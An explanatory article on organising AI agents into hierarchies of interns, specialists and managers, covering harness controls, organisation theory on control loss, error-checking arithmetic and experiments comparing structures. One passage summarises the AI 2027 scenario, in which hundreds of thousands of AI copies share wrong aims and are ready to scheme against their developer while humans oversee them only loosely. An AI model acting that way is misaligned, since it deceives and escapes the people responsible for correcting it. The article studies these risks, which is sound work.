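# Hierarchies of AI agents, from intern to manager, and the prompts that hold them together

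## The proposal to arrange AI agents as interns, specialists and managers

A hierarchy of AI agents is a group of AI systems in which some plan the work and assign its parts, while others carry out those parts and report back. People who build and write about these systems mostly use workplace terms for the agents, such as manager, specialist and intern. The idea goes back at least to AI safety research of the mid-2010s. It became office advice in 2023, soon after chatbots came into wide use. By 2026 it had become working software and, in part, a stated research goal of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In most current designs, agents pass instructions down and reports back up in ordinary written language.

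The proposals share a vocabulary but have different purposes. Some are about how far to trust a single AI system with a job, and others are about getting thousands of systems to work together. One of the oldest was a plan for keeping AI faithful to human intentions.

### Agents, prompts, context windows and harnesses

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An *agent* is a language model that works on a task in many steps, calling tools such as a web search or a spreadsheet and reading the results before taking the next step. A model's *prompt* is the text it acts on, including the user's request and any standing instructions about the model's role, such as to act as a contract analyst and give a page number for every figure.

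A model's *context window* is the limit on how much text it can take into account at one time. Developers measure it in *tokens*, each about three quarters of an English word, and also charge for the use of a model by the token. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) compares this limit to bounded rationality, organisation theorists' term for the narrow attention and memory that prevent any one person from handling a complex problem alone. Firms cope by splitting problems up and routing information to the right people, and by this argument groups of agents need structure for the same reason.

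The *harness* is the ordinary program around the model that runs the tools, passes the messages and enforces limits. A rule for an agent can be put in the prompt or in the harness. An agent can disobey a prompt that tells it not to send e-mail, but it can't use an e-mail tool that the harness leaves out.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) describes a harness that General Reasoning explicitly modelled on a firm. One agent, the "CEO", receives the task and starts in a planning mode, where it decides how many specialists to hire, up to eight, and what role each will have, such as "Data Engineer". The harness then starts the specialists. Every agent, including the CEO, runs on the same model with the same weights, the numerical settings that training produces. An agent's role comes only from the text it starts from and the material that accumulates in its context as it works. The CEO can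 change each specialist's tools, or fire it and hire another, but the harness stops the CEO from exceeding its headcount. Messages wait for the recipient's next turn, so they never interrupt work in progress. Specialists can send reports to the CEO, post in shared channels and read any teammate's complete working record.

### What makes a role junior or senior

Intern-like and manager-like roles differ in how long the task runs, how much the agent may decide on its own, what it can access, how closely someone checks the result, and whether it may direct other agents. An intern-like agent might pull figures out of one document, with access only to that document, and pass them to a reviewer who checks every line. A manager-like agent receives a goal, divides it into tasks, chooses which agents to start and judges what they return, and a person reviews only the finished product or the exceptions.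 At least one experiment has labelled its agents managers, specialists and interns.

These properties need not rise together. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses "research intern" for a system that works under a person's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an experienced researcher several days. Such tasks are long for an intern, but the role is still junior because a person defines the task and directs the work.

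Length of task and the right to direct others also come apart. The software engineer Addy Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, complains that most arguments about autonomy confuse how far one agent may go alone with how well someone can coordinate many. An agent that works for hours to bring a web page's loading time under one second has plenty of freedom and directs nobody. Osmani still finds a single scale handy for everyday use and sets out six levels:

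- At level 0 the agent only makes suggestions.
- At level 1 it acts, but asks before anything consequential.
- At level 2 it takes a bounded task with an agreed definition of "done".
- At level 3 it pursues a measurable goal until it meets a stopping condition.
- At level 4 several agents work in parallel on separate slices of a job, and the hard part is choosing the slices.
- At level 5 a manager agent wakes on a trigger, such as a new entry in a list of software faults. It dispatches workers, checks and retries their work, and calls a person when set conditions arise.

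The intern-like role corresponds roughly to levels 1 and 2. Osmani says the right level for a task depends on how easily someone can check and undo the work, so even a capable agent may belong at level 1 on a job with no reliable test of success.

*Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes an agent's permissions, which cover what it can read, call and write to, from its privileges, which cover the changes it can make to the organisation itself, such as approving work, starting new agents or halting them. Both tend to grow with rank in a company, but Zhu's design separates them. Agents that do the work can write only to a temporary store. Reviewers can approve changes, but only while a particular case is open. Supervisors can see nearly everything but can change almost nothing. The design shows that "more senior" can mean several incompatible things, but the paper is an argument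 about design with little performance data, since Zhu has only built a prototype and run small tests.

### One request through three tiers

Suppose a purchasing officer has contracts from three suppliers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and types, "Compare these contracts and recommend one, without contacting the suppliers." If each contract is 20,000 words, or about 27,000 tokens, all three come to about 80,000 tokens. Many current models can read that much at once, so a single agent could do the job. Larger jobs would not fit, but this small one is enough to show how a hierarchy of agents works.

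In a three-tier arrangement, the manager agent splits the request into costs and legal terms and starts a specialist for each. Each specialist starts three interns, one per contract, which brings the total to nine agents.

| Agent | What its context holds | What it can touch | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The officer's request; later, two specialist reports | The reports; controls to start and stop specialists | Down: a brief for each specialist. Up: a one-page recommendation |
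| Cost specialist | The manager's brief; later, three lists of price clauses | All three contracts, a spreadsheet, controls to start three interns | Down: one extraction order per contract. Up: a cost comparison with open questions |
| Terms specialist | The manager's brief; later, three lists of liability and termination clauses | All three contracts, controls to start three interns | Down: one extraction order per contract. Up: a ranking by legal risk with open questions |
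| Each of six interns | One extraction order; one contract | That contract, read-only | Up: a list of clauses with page numbers |

The specialists and interns never receive the officer's own words. They work from instructions that the tier above has written, so the quality of those instructions greatly affects their work. Osmani's list of what a brief should contain is a fair guide: the goal, the scope, what is not part of the goal, the tools and permissions, a stopping condition, the evidence to return, whom to ask if something goes wrong, and a budget. For the cost specialist, the manager might write: "Estimate the three-year cost of each contract at 10,000 units a quarter. Use only the three files. Do not contact the suppliers. Give a page for every figure. List whatever the contracts leave open, then stop."

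Suppose the intern reading Cedar's contract lists a clause from page 31 that caps price increases at 3% a year but lapses if orders drop below 8,000 units a quarter. The specialist, assuming orders of 10,000 units, writes "increases capped at 3%", and the manager recommends Cedar. Each step is defensible, but the purchasing officer, who knows that one of the company's plants will close in spring, reads a page that omits the condition. According to Liu (2026) in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, one typical weakness of agent groups is that context drops out as work passes from one agent to the next, and the receiving agent treats a compressed summary as authoritative.

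The ban on contacting suppliers has to be passed down the hierarchy, so the manager must copy it into two briefs. If a specialist then leaves it out of an order and a clause in Cedar's contract is ambiguous, the obvious way to clear it up is to write to Cedar. No agent could do so with the tools in the table, which don't include e-mail. But if the terms specialist had an e-mail tool for consulting the company's lawyers, only the wording of the prompts would enforce the ban, unless the harness accepted only internal addresses. Zhu insists on this last kind of control, in which an agent's text can propose an action but a program outside the model determines whether it goes through.

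### Where the proposals come from

In 2023 the case for treating AI as a junior was that it made things up. Ethan Mollick (2023), who teaches management at the Wharton School, advised office workers in *On-boarding your AI Intern* to treat a chatbot as an odd but tireless intern, tell it what role to play, and learn by trial what it did well. He distinguished delegated tasks, which a person hands over and then reviews, from automated ones, which nobody checks. He expected very few tasks to be automated for the time being, because the models made too many mistakes. Telling a model that it was a marketing writer gave it context and an audience but did not make it an expert. Mollick called the intern comparison "a very loose analogy", and the models he described are long out of date, but how much review a task needs still depends on how reliable the model is.

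OpenAI also uses "intern" to name a milestone. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal by its own measurements, which include how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. People at the company still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI's reasons for going further are that automated research would make advanced AI cheaper and could speed up work on safety. It says it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do the work of improving AI systems. Its definition of an intern does not require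 one agent to direct another, and the planned researcher would differ from the intern mainly in having more discretion.

Delegation between AI systems has an older source with a different motive. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described an imaginary machine that answers any question as a certain person would if that person could also use the machine. To answer a hard question, the person breaks it into parts and gives them to copies of themselves, who can break up the parts further, forming a tree of assistants. Christiano offered the tree as a way to define what a person would conclude after a great deal of careful thought.

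A version that one could in principle train appears in Ajeya Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. A person H first trains an assistant A[0] to imitate how H works. The assistant is no cleverer than H, but it is faster, and H can run many copies, with one arranging meetings, another ordering lunch and another balancing a budget. Cotra compares H to a chief executive who gets far more done in a day by delegating. "Amplify" is the name for H together with the copies, and "distill" for training a new, faster assistant to reproduce what that whole group does. The procedure then repeats:

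A[t+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[t]))

A reader's comment on Cotra's post shows how quickly the imitated group grows. If the first assistant is useless and H uses two copies in each round, the assistant imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people after *n* rounds, or 1,023 people after ten, because each round doubles the group and adds one person.

The purpose was alignment, that is, keeping an AI system's behaviour in line with what its users want. Training by imitation keeps a system close to known human behaviour but also limits it to human ability. Christiano hoped to gain ability through delegation while keeping each step imitative. According to Cotra, this works only if neither the delegating nor the distilling introduces aims that H does not share, and if at least some people can solve arbitrarily hard problems just by delegating to assistants about as capable as themselves. Today's hierarchies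 still delegate through a tree of agents but have mostly dropped the imitative training that was meant to keep it safe. Zarov and colleagues, for example, train their agents by rewarding the organisation's results. This is close to the "broad" reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) that Cotra puts at the risky end of the range, so the safety argument for Christiano's tree does not apply to such systems.

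Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) argues that AI managers could escape the limits of human ones, because firms can copy AI workers but not people. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot directly oversee 200,000 employees. An AI in his post could run as many copies of itself as the company had computers for, and those copies could replace all 30,000 middle managers and review every piece of code. Patel expects such a firm to be free of the principal–agent problem, which is that employees may pursue their own goals or lack the judgement to serve the owner's. A central AI would also absorb whatever its copies learned, and the copies would exchange internal numerical representations instead of sentences, leaving almost no room for misunderstanding.

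Patel gave this a 25% chance of roughly describing future firms, and the essay concerns systems able to do almost anything a person can. It offers little support for hierarchies joined by prompts, because the firms it describes do without written messages. In one footnote, Patel concedes that the principal–agent problem would return in a more severe form between the all-knowing AI management and shareholders who know no more than they do now. In another, he suggests that forcing communication through words may be useful because it makes the sender compress information into something worth passing on.

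*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2025), starts from the same fact about copying but describes a much worse outcome. In January 2027, each researcher at a fictional company called OpenBrain in effect manages a team of AIs. By June, 250,000 copies of one model form a corporation inside the corporation, with its own subdivisions and managers. The human researchers mostly try to keep up with what it produces, although removing them would still slow the work by half. By September, the staff oversee the AIs roughly as a board of directors oversees a company. The copies share aims, as Patel supposes, but they are the wrong aims, and the collective is ready to scheme against OpenBrain. When the scenario was published, Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

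In the story told by *AI 2027*, large organisations made of copies of the earlier model, Agent-2, do not work very well, even though the individual agents are clever. OpenBrain therefore has to train the next model on research problems that a thousand copies must solve together. Zarov and colleagues have since tried joint training in practice, with at most nine agents.

### Three claims that often travel together

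Much of the discussion conflates the claims that agents will gain seniority as they improve, that they will manage other agents, and that the best structure will resemble a human company. A person can consistently accept any one of these and reject the other two.

OpenAI's roadmap is about seniority. A single very capable agent could become more senior by taking on longer and vaguer assignments, without any hierarchy among agents. So far, OpenAI's agents have advanced more within the junior grades than beyond them. OpenAI's record shows researchers handing over longer and more complex tasks, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote between January and August 2026.

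AI may also not move up through firms in the order the intern picture suggests, from junior work to management. In *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history, companies with no human workers appear in 2032, mostly as gimmicks. Over the next few years firms automate their management layers, and many are left with a human board, human employees doing tasks that suit people, and effectively no humans in between. Cheap general-purpose robots reach the remaining physical jobs only in the late 2030s. This is fiction and proves nothing about the 2030s, but it illustrates how the intern picture assumes that work which is junior for people is also easier for machines. Much of management consists of reading, writing and choosing between options, and language models may well be able to do that before they can stock a warehouse.

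Agents already manage other agents in a modest sense. The agents at OpenAI start their own subagents, and the CEO agent in Avalon-M1 hires and fires. But that CEO is the same model as its staff. "Manager" describes an agent's position in the flow of messages and controls, and the agent in that position need not be more capable than the agents below it. So the ability to delegate does not yet show that agents have developed more senior judgement.

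The company claim is the most specific, and engineers have taken it literally. *OrgAgent* (2026) divides a group of agents into governance, execution and compliance layers. According to the management research it draws on, flat organisations have short lines of communication and more autonomy but weaker control, while hierarchical ones have several levels of authority, closer supervision and clearer roles.

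The most interesting support for the company claim comes from Zarov and colleagues, whose agents formed a middle tier without being told to. Training rewarded the organisation's results under a time limit. As training went on, the share of hires with a lead role rose from about 1% to 11% on software-building tasks, and teams' information came to flow through their leads. This is evidence that some hierarchy improves results under those conditions, but it does not show a firm emerging from nothing.

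The harness already had a CEO with the power to hire and fire. Training added a layer beneath the CEO, but nearly nine in ten hires still led nobody. The model may also use company-like roles partly because it learned from human writing, which is full of companies.

### Whether agents need ranks at all

Companies have ranks partly because their workers are people. Retraining an accountant as a lawyer takes years, an idle employee still draws a salary, and the prospect of promotion keeps people working. As Liu points out, agents have no careers to pursue or status to defend, and a company can copy, reset or redeploy them with few social consequences.

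Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, concludes that fixed roles may constrain agents unnecessarily. An agent can change its specialism instantly, take in the whole organisation's context and cost nothing while idle. In the arrangement Dochkina favours, agents take turns in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of those before it, then picks a role or abstains. With the three supplier contracts, the first agent might compare prices. The second might read that comparison and turn to the termination clauses, and a third might find nothing to add and abstain. In Dochkina's experiment, strong models did better with this arrangement than with a central coordinator, while weaker models did better with fixed roles.

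The premise that switching takes no extra work holds only before the task begins. An agent that has spent an hour on Cedar's contract has 27,000 tokens of it in context, along with its own notes, and a replacement has to read all that again. In Avalon-M1, specialists differ only in their context, so changing an agent's role midway means discarding or rebuilding what made it a specialist.

The amount of reading also grows quickly as agents are added. If each of *N* agents contributes and reads everything its predecessors produced, the group performs N(N − 1)/2 readings, which is 120 for sixteen agents and 4,950 for a hundred. Abstentions reduce the number. Dochkina's claim that an agent can take in the full organisational context is in tension with the argument in *Artificial Organisations* that structure is necessary because context windows are limited. Which of them is right depends largely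 on the size of the job, since three contracts fit in one window but a manufacturer's complete purchasing archive probably does not.

Zhu's approach to this disagreement is the most useful. Zhu argues that agents need a way to combine information but not a status hierarchy. A job whose steps follow one another may need only a single chain of agents. A job with many parallel parts may need a tree, because the agent that combines the results has a finite context window. Zhu would copy a feature of human organisations only after identifying the constraint it deals with and checking that agents face the same one. Promotion fails that test because it exists to motivate people. Splitting the reading among several agents passes once the documents outgrow one context window. A separate check before any e-mail leaves the company also passes, since agents make mistakes too, but the checking agent need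 not rank above the one that wrote the message.

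## What organisation theory and simple models predict

Zhu would copy a layer from human firms only where agents face the constraint that the layer relieves. Economists and computer scientists described several such constraints between the 1960s and 2000. They argued that dividing a job limits the damage from any one mistake and saves scarce expertise for hard cases, but that each handoff loses part of what the person at the top wanted.

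### Work that comes apart cleanly

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by phone calls. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit and joins ten larger units into a watch, which makes 111 small assemblies in all. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part, Tempus finishes about 44 of every million watches he starts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), while Hora finishes nine in ten of his assemblies (0.99¹⁰). Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, because Simon's shortcut counts only five parts per attempt for Hora when most attempts run to the full ten, but Hora is still far faster.

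For agents, the equivalent of a stable unit is a finished piece of work that survives later failures, such as a checked list of Cedar's price clauses. A single agent that saves each finished list to a file gets much of Hora's advantage without a manager. Simon used "hierarchy" for any system of parts within parts, whether or not one part has authority over another, and reserved "formal hierarchy" for the kind with bosses.

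Whether the parts of a task can safely go to different agents depends on how strongly they affect one another. Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if the links between its parts are weak but not negligible. In the short run each part behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends only on their aggregate behaviour. His example is a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. The cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within hours, while the rooms take days to even out, so after a few hours one thermometer per room is enough to describe the whole building. This is the best theoretical justification for short reports, because it shows that a manager can do without the details of one part if the other parts respond only to its average.

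By this test, the purchasing job in the three-supplier example divides well by supplier, but less clearly into costs and legal terms. A clause in Birch's contract almost never changes what Cedar's contract means, so one intern per contract is fairly safe. Costs and legal terms within the same contract are more closely linked, since a right to terminate early changes what a three-year price is worth. By Simon's reasoning, a specialist for each supplier would be better than one for costs and one for terms, though somebody would then have to make the three cost estimates comparable.

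### Passing only the exceptions upward

Simon's argument concerns the structure of the work, while *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) starts from how hard it can be to match each problem with someone who can solve it. When it is hard, a natural arrangement is for production workers to learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialised problem solvers. The upper layer handles the exceptions, and most of the work never reaches it.

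Trying a small model first can save a lot of money. Suppose the small model costs 1 unit per problem, a strong model costs 10, and the small model can settle 80% of problems. Sending only the rest to the strong model brings the average cost to 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 units per problem, compared with 10 for using the strong model throughout. The arrangement saves money as long as the small model passes fewer than 90% of problems to the strong one.

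All this depends on the worker recognising what it can't handle. If the small model wrongly treats five problems in a hundred as easy, those five never reach the strong model. This happened with Cedar's price cap, when the cost specialist had the exception in front of it but didn't recognise it as one. Garicano's reason for layers also weakens when every tier runs on the same model, as in General Reasoning's Avalon-M1. The CEO agent there may have a better view of the task, but it has the same training as the specialist that asks it for help.

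### What each handoff loses

The main argument against layers comes from Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), which defines control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. Williamson drew on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments, in which people passed material along a chain. After eighteen people had redrawn an owl, each from the previous person's copy, it had become a recognisable cat. Bartlett's subjects were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

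van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, set out the model in detail. If every handoff preserves the same fraction, an organisation with *n* levels keeps a^(n − 1) of the original intent, because *n* levels have *n* − 1 handoffs between them. Counting handoffs directly, *k* of them leave aᵏ. The purchasing officer's request goes to a manager, then a specialist, then an intern, and at *a* = 0.9 those three handoffs leave 0.9³, or 73%.

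Williamson expected the loss even when subordinates fully share their superior's objectives, so his argument also applies to the firm of AI copies that Dwarkesh Patel hopes would escape the principal–agent problem. Shared aims would remove one source of trouble, but a copy that receives an incomplete brief will still do incomplete work.

Large organisations can still be worthwhile despite control loss. If each manager has *s* subordinates, one more layer multiplies the number of production workers by *s* and their useful output by *a* × *s*. With ten subordinates per manager and *a* = 0.9, the firm pays for ten times as many workers and gets nine times as much done. That may be well worth it for a layer or two, but the shortfall compounds with each layer, and Williamson used this to derive a limit on the firm's best size.

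A taller organisation can keep more control than a flatter one. A hundred workers need three levels if every manager has ten subordinates, but four if every manager has five. At *a* = 0.9, the flatter arrangement preserves 81% of the intent and the taller one 73%. However, a manager with five subordinates can give each more attention. If this raises *a* above about 0.93, the taller arrangement preserves more than 81%.

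Marris and Mueller (1980) held that effective monitoring could stop errors from building up, so that a firm could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that no copy can be more faithful than its original. Their objection is sound when each level only passes on what it received, but weaker when someone can compare the work with the first instruction. If the harness attaches the officer's own sentence to every extraction order, the ban on contacting suppliers no longer depends on three rewrites to preserve it.

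Agents also lose information at different points from people. Passing on a message involves formulating, transmitting, receiving and remembering it. A harness delivers text exactly, and an agent can reread any message still in its context, but the sender may still leave something out or the recipient may misread it. So *a* could well be higher for agents than for office workers, though the theory gives no estimate of how much higher.

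### Summaries and the span of one manager

Reports going up the hierarchy are subject to a stricter limit. Let T be the fact the officer cares about, such as which supplier will really be cheapest, X the three contracts, and Y a summary whose writer learned about T only from X. Then

I(T; Y) ≤ I(T; X)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. A summary of the summary can again only keep the same amount or lose some. However capable the manager is, it can't recover the 8,000-unit condition in Cedar's contract from a report that omits it. It may know other relevant facts, such as a plant closure, but those come from outside the report.

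A summary can still be more useful than its source because the reader has limited attention. One can estimate this limit for an agent. If a context window holds *W* tokens, the manager needs *B* of them for its own instructions and notes, and each worker sends *m* reports of *r* tokens, the manager can fit reports from at most (W − B)/(m × r) workers. With a window of 200,000 tokens, 50,000 for the manager's own use and five reports of 3,000 tokens from each worker, that is ten workers. Cutting the reports to 300 tokens would make room for a hundred workers, with a tenth of the detail on each. Williamson described the same trade-off in human executives, who must give up some detail about their old divisions to take in news from a new one.

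Adding layers of managers gets around the limit only by discarding more information. Suppose 1,000 workers write 3,000 tokens each, and every manager reads ten reports and writes one of the same length. The agent at the top reads 30,000 tokens, equal to 1% of the 3 million that the workers wrote. It could open any worker's file, so the window limits only how much it can follow at one time. But a summary that leaves out Cedar's condition gives it no reason to look.

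### Errors, checks and copies of one model

The case for a manager is stronger if it checks work as well as relaying it. Suppose *n* workers each make a mistake with probability *p*, any uncorrected mistake spoils the result, and a manager catches and repairs a share *d* of the mistakes. Each worker then contributes an uncorrected mistake with probability p(1 − d), and the result fails with probability

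1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

For *p* = 5%, this gives:

| Workers | No checking | Manager catches 75% | Manager catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 4% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 12% | 2% |
| 40 | 87% | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 72% | 22% |

Checking cuts the failure rate for a group of ten workers from 40% to 12%. But a group of forty checked workers fails as often as ten unchecked ones, so a growing organisation needs better checking to keep its failure rate from rising.

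The formula also assumes that managers never spoil good work. If a manager wrongly "corrects" a fraction *f* of sound results, each worker's contribution is bad with probability p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f. With *p* = 5% and *d* = 0.75, checking has no net benefit once *f* reaches about 4%. The threshold is this low because most work is already right, so a reviewer has many more chances to spoil a sound result than to fix a bad one.

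All these figures assume that the workers' mistakes are independent and that the manager is equally likely to catch any of them. Both assumptions are less likely to hold when the agents are copies of one model. As Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, agents that share a model, or run on closely related ones, tend to go wrong in the same places. Ten of them therefore offer fewer independent opinions than ten people would.

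Shared mistakes among workers help with some jobs and hurt with others. Suppose each worker is wrong 5% of the time. A job that needs ten copies to all be right would fail about 40% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but only 5% of the time if they always failed together. Voting, however, would become useless if workers always erred together. When three workers read the same clause, the majority is wrong in about 0.7% of cases if their mistakes are independent, but in 5% if they always make the same ones, which is no better than using a single reader.

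Mistakes that worker and manager share are more harmful because the manager doesn't catch them. Suppose both are the same model, half of the workers' mistakes are misreadings the manager would also make, and the manager catches 75% of the rest. It then catches only 37.5% of all mistakes (*d* = 0.375), and ten workers fail 27% of the time instead of 12%. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, proves error limits for circuits with redundant checks and allows for correlation between errors. Correlation can greatly increase the error rate. Two approvers who are each wrong 5% of the time are both wrong in 0.25% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 2.6% if the correlation is 0.5. A different model, or an ordinary program that looks up the cited page, may therefore be a better reviewer than another copy of the worker's model.

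### Agent organisations before language models

Researchers were designing organisations of software agents by 1980. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how networked computers can distribute work through a process similar to tendering. In its simulated example, a network of sensors and processors maintains a map of vehicle traffic. A processor that needs sensor data acts as a manager and announces the task, along with the eligibility rules, the required contents of a bid and a deadline. Each sensor station bids to the manager it identifies as nearest. The manager then awards contracts to a set of stations that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors.

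In Smith's design, "manager" and "contractor" are temporary roles, and one machine can hold both at once on different contracts. A contractor may divide its task further and award parts to others, becoming their manager. This subcontracting creates a hierarchy without anyone assigning ranks in advance. The design suggests that each task needs somebody responsible for it, but not necessarily a permanent layer of managers. It relied on bids that described a machine's abilities accurately, which is easy when the bid lists sensors but may be harder when a language model describes its own skills.

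*A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (Horling and Lesser, 2005) covers nine forms of multi-agent organisation, including hierarchies, teams, coalitions, markets and matrix organisations. Horling and Lesser report that the choice of form can have a significant, measurable effect on performance, and that each form has strengths and weaknesses.

*Designing Tree-Structured Organizations for Computational Agents* (So and Durfee, 1996) analyses how a tree's expected performance depends on its span of control, and applies the analysis to gathering information from many places. A simpler job, adding up 1,000 numbers, shows the kind of trade-off involved. One agent needs 999 additions. Ten workers can do 99 each in parallel, after which a manager reads ten subtotals and does nine more. If reading a message takes as long as *c* additions, the total time is 108 + 10*c*, so the tree is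 faster than the single agent if *c* is below about 89. Using a hundred workers under ten middle managers changes the time to 27 + 20*c*, which beats the smaller tree only if *c* is below about 8. Slower communication therefore favours shallower trees and, eventually, a single agent.

Addition is also the ideal case for delegation, because a subtotal contains everything the final answer needs from its numbers, whereas most summaries of a contract leave out something the final answer needs.

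### The manager's job as a formal game

Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, bring many of these concerns into one model. They treat a manager agent and its workers, who may be AI systems or people, as players in a *partially observable stochastic game*. In such a game several players act in a shared environment, each sees only part of it, chance affects what happens next, and the players may want different things. Its components, applied to the purchasing job, are:

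| Component | What it covers | In the purchasing job |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, I | The manager and all workers | Manager, two specialists, six interns |
| State, S | Task graph, workers, messages, finished documents, and the client's preferences | Which lists exist, who is working on what, how the officer weighs price against risk |
| Actions, Aᵢ | For the manager: inspect work, change the task graph, assign tasks, send messages | Ask for a second reading of Cedar's contract |
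| Observations, Oᵢ | The part of the state that agent *i* can see | An intern sees one order and one contract |
| Dynamics, P | The chance of each next state and set of observations, given everyone's actions | A specialist may finish late or make a mistake |
| Rewards, Rᵢ | What agent *i* tries to achieve | A good recommendation for the manager; a complete list for an intern |

The game starts from a state drawn at random from a distribution b⁰. Hard constraints must always hold, and breaking one brings a large penalty. The ban on contacting suppliers would be a hard constraint. Soft constraints may be broken, but doing so still brings some penalty.

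The model separates two ways delegation can fail. An intern that never learns about the ban has an observation problem, while one that knows about it but cares only about completing its list has a reward problem. If all agents have the same reward, only the problems of observation and chance remain. If rewards differ, Masters and colleagues propose looking for a combination of strategies that is stable, meaning no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone, and efficient, meaning no alternative would benefit one agent without harming another. This defines good management but doesn't explain how to find such a combination, particularly when the client's preferences change halfway through.

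They also built a simulator with 20 workflows and tested GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, as the manager. A version that assigned every task at the start scored 0.502 on goal completion. One that reasoned about its next action at each step scored 0.313, and one restricted to randomly chosen actions scored 0.135. The step-by-step manager kept to constraints better (0.589 against 0.475) but was slow, taking 46.9 simulated hours on average, largely because tasks waiting on simulated humans held up others. Masters and colleagues infer that a manager's interventions can do harm. That is plausible, but the simulator stopped a run after 100 management actions, so the scores may partly reflect how efficiently each manager used them. All three versions had a manager, so the comparison doesn't test whether having one is better than having none.

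### What does not carry over from human firms

Some of the classical theory addresses problems that agents don't have, such as wages and careers. In Williamson's model, each rank earns more than the one below it, so a tall hierarchy is expensive to staff. Each layer of agents uses tokens, but a manager running on the same model as its workers costs the same per token. Taller hierarchies are therefore cheaper to staff with agents, but the lower cost doesn't make them follow the original request any more closely.

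Operators can also roll an agent back to an earlier state, replay its work or fork it to try alternatives, as Lattimer and colleagues note. Rolling back weakens the watchmaker argument, since an agent whose state is saved regularly loses little work when interrupted, even on a task like Tempus's watch. Forking lets an operator give twenty copies the same brief and count how many do what the sender meant, which would make Williamson's *a* measurable. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's simulation suggests that in every organisation, hierarchical or not, control eventually falls so low that the superior lacks the information to diagnose what is wrong. Saved states might ease this problem, because an operator can restart a group of agents from a known good state if somebody notices the decline.

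The least familiar difference is how agents respond to authority. In older multi-agent systems, programmers fixed each component's response in its code. According to *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026), a manager's instruction to a language model both assigns a task and changes the text the worker writes. In the theory of human teams that the paper draws on, a leader's influence changes what the other members believe. Language models may simply comply, even though there was no penalty for ignoring an order in the paper's experiment.

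An analyst who disagrees with a manager's correction may argue, or stay doubtful and say so later, while an agent may rewrite the passage as told whether or not the correction was right. Williamson's fraction counts the intentions that the work satisfies, and faithfully carrying out a wrong correction satisfies none of them, though a manager who sees the instruction followed could easily mistake this for control.

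## Experiments comparing hierarchies, flat teams and single agents

Theory alone can't establish how much is lost in a handoff or how many mistakes a manager catches. Experiments can measure the combined effect of such factors by giving the same tasks to agents in different arrangements and scoring the results. For a fair comparison, a group of five agents should get the same total computing power as a single agent, because the single agent would also do better with more time to think. Some researchers control for this more strictly than others, which explains some of their disagreement.

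### The same tasks under five structures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison. It tested five structures on six benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring), using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 configurations. Every structure had the same tools, task prompts and cap on total steps, so each agent in a group got fewer steps than an agent working alone.

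The structures were:

- a single agent;
- independent agents, whose answers a final step joins together without comparing them;
- a centralised group, in which a manager divides the task among workers who can't talk to each other, and then combines what they return;
- a decentralised group, in which equals debate in rounds until they agree;
- a hybrid, with a manager and some messages between workers.

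The table shows how independent agents and managed groups did relative to a single agent.

| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Independent agents | Group with a manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 0.349 | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 0.318 | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench) | 0.344 | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 0.629 | −11% | −1.2% |
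| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 0.522 | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 0.568 | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The same kind of manager nearly doubled the score on one benchmark and halved it on another. Agents debating as equals did almost as well as agents under a manager on financial analysis (+74.5%), and somewhat better on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The average change across all benchmarks and group structures was −0.3%.

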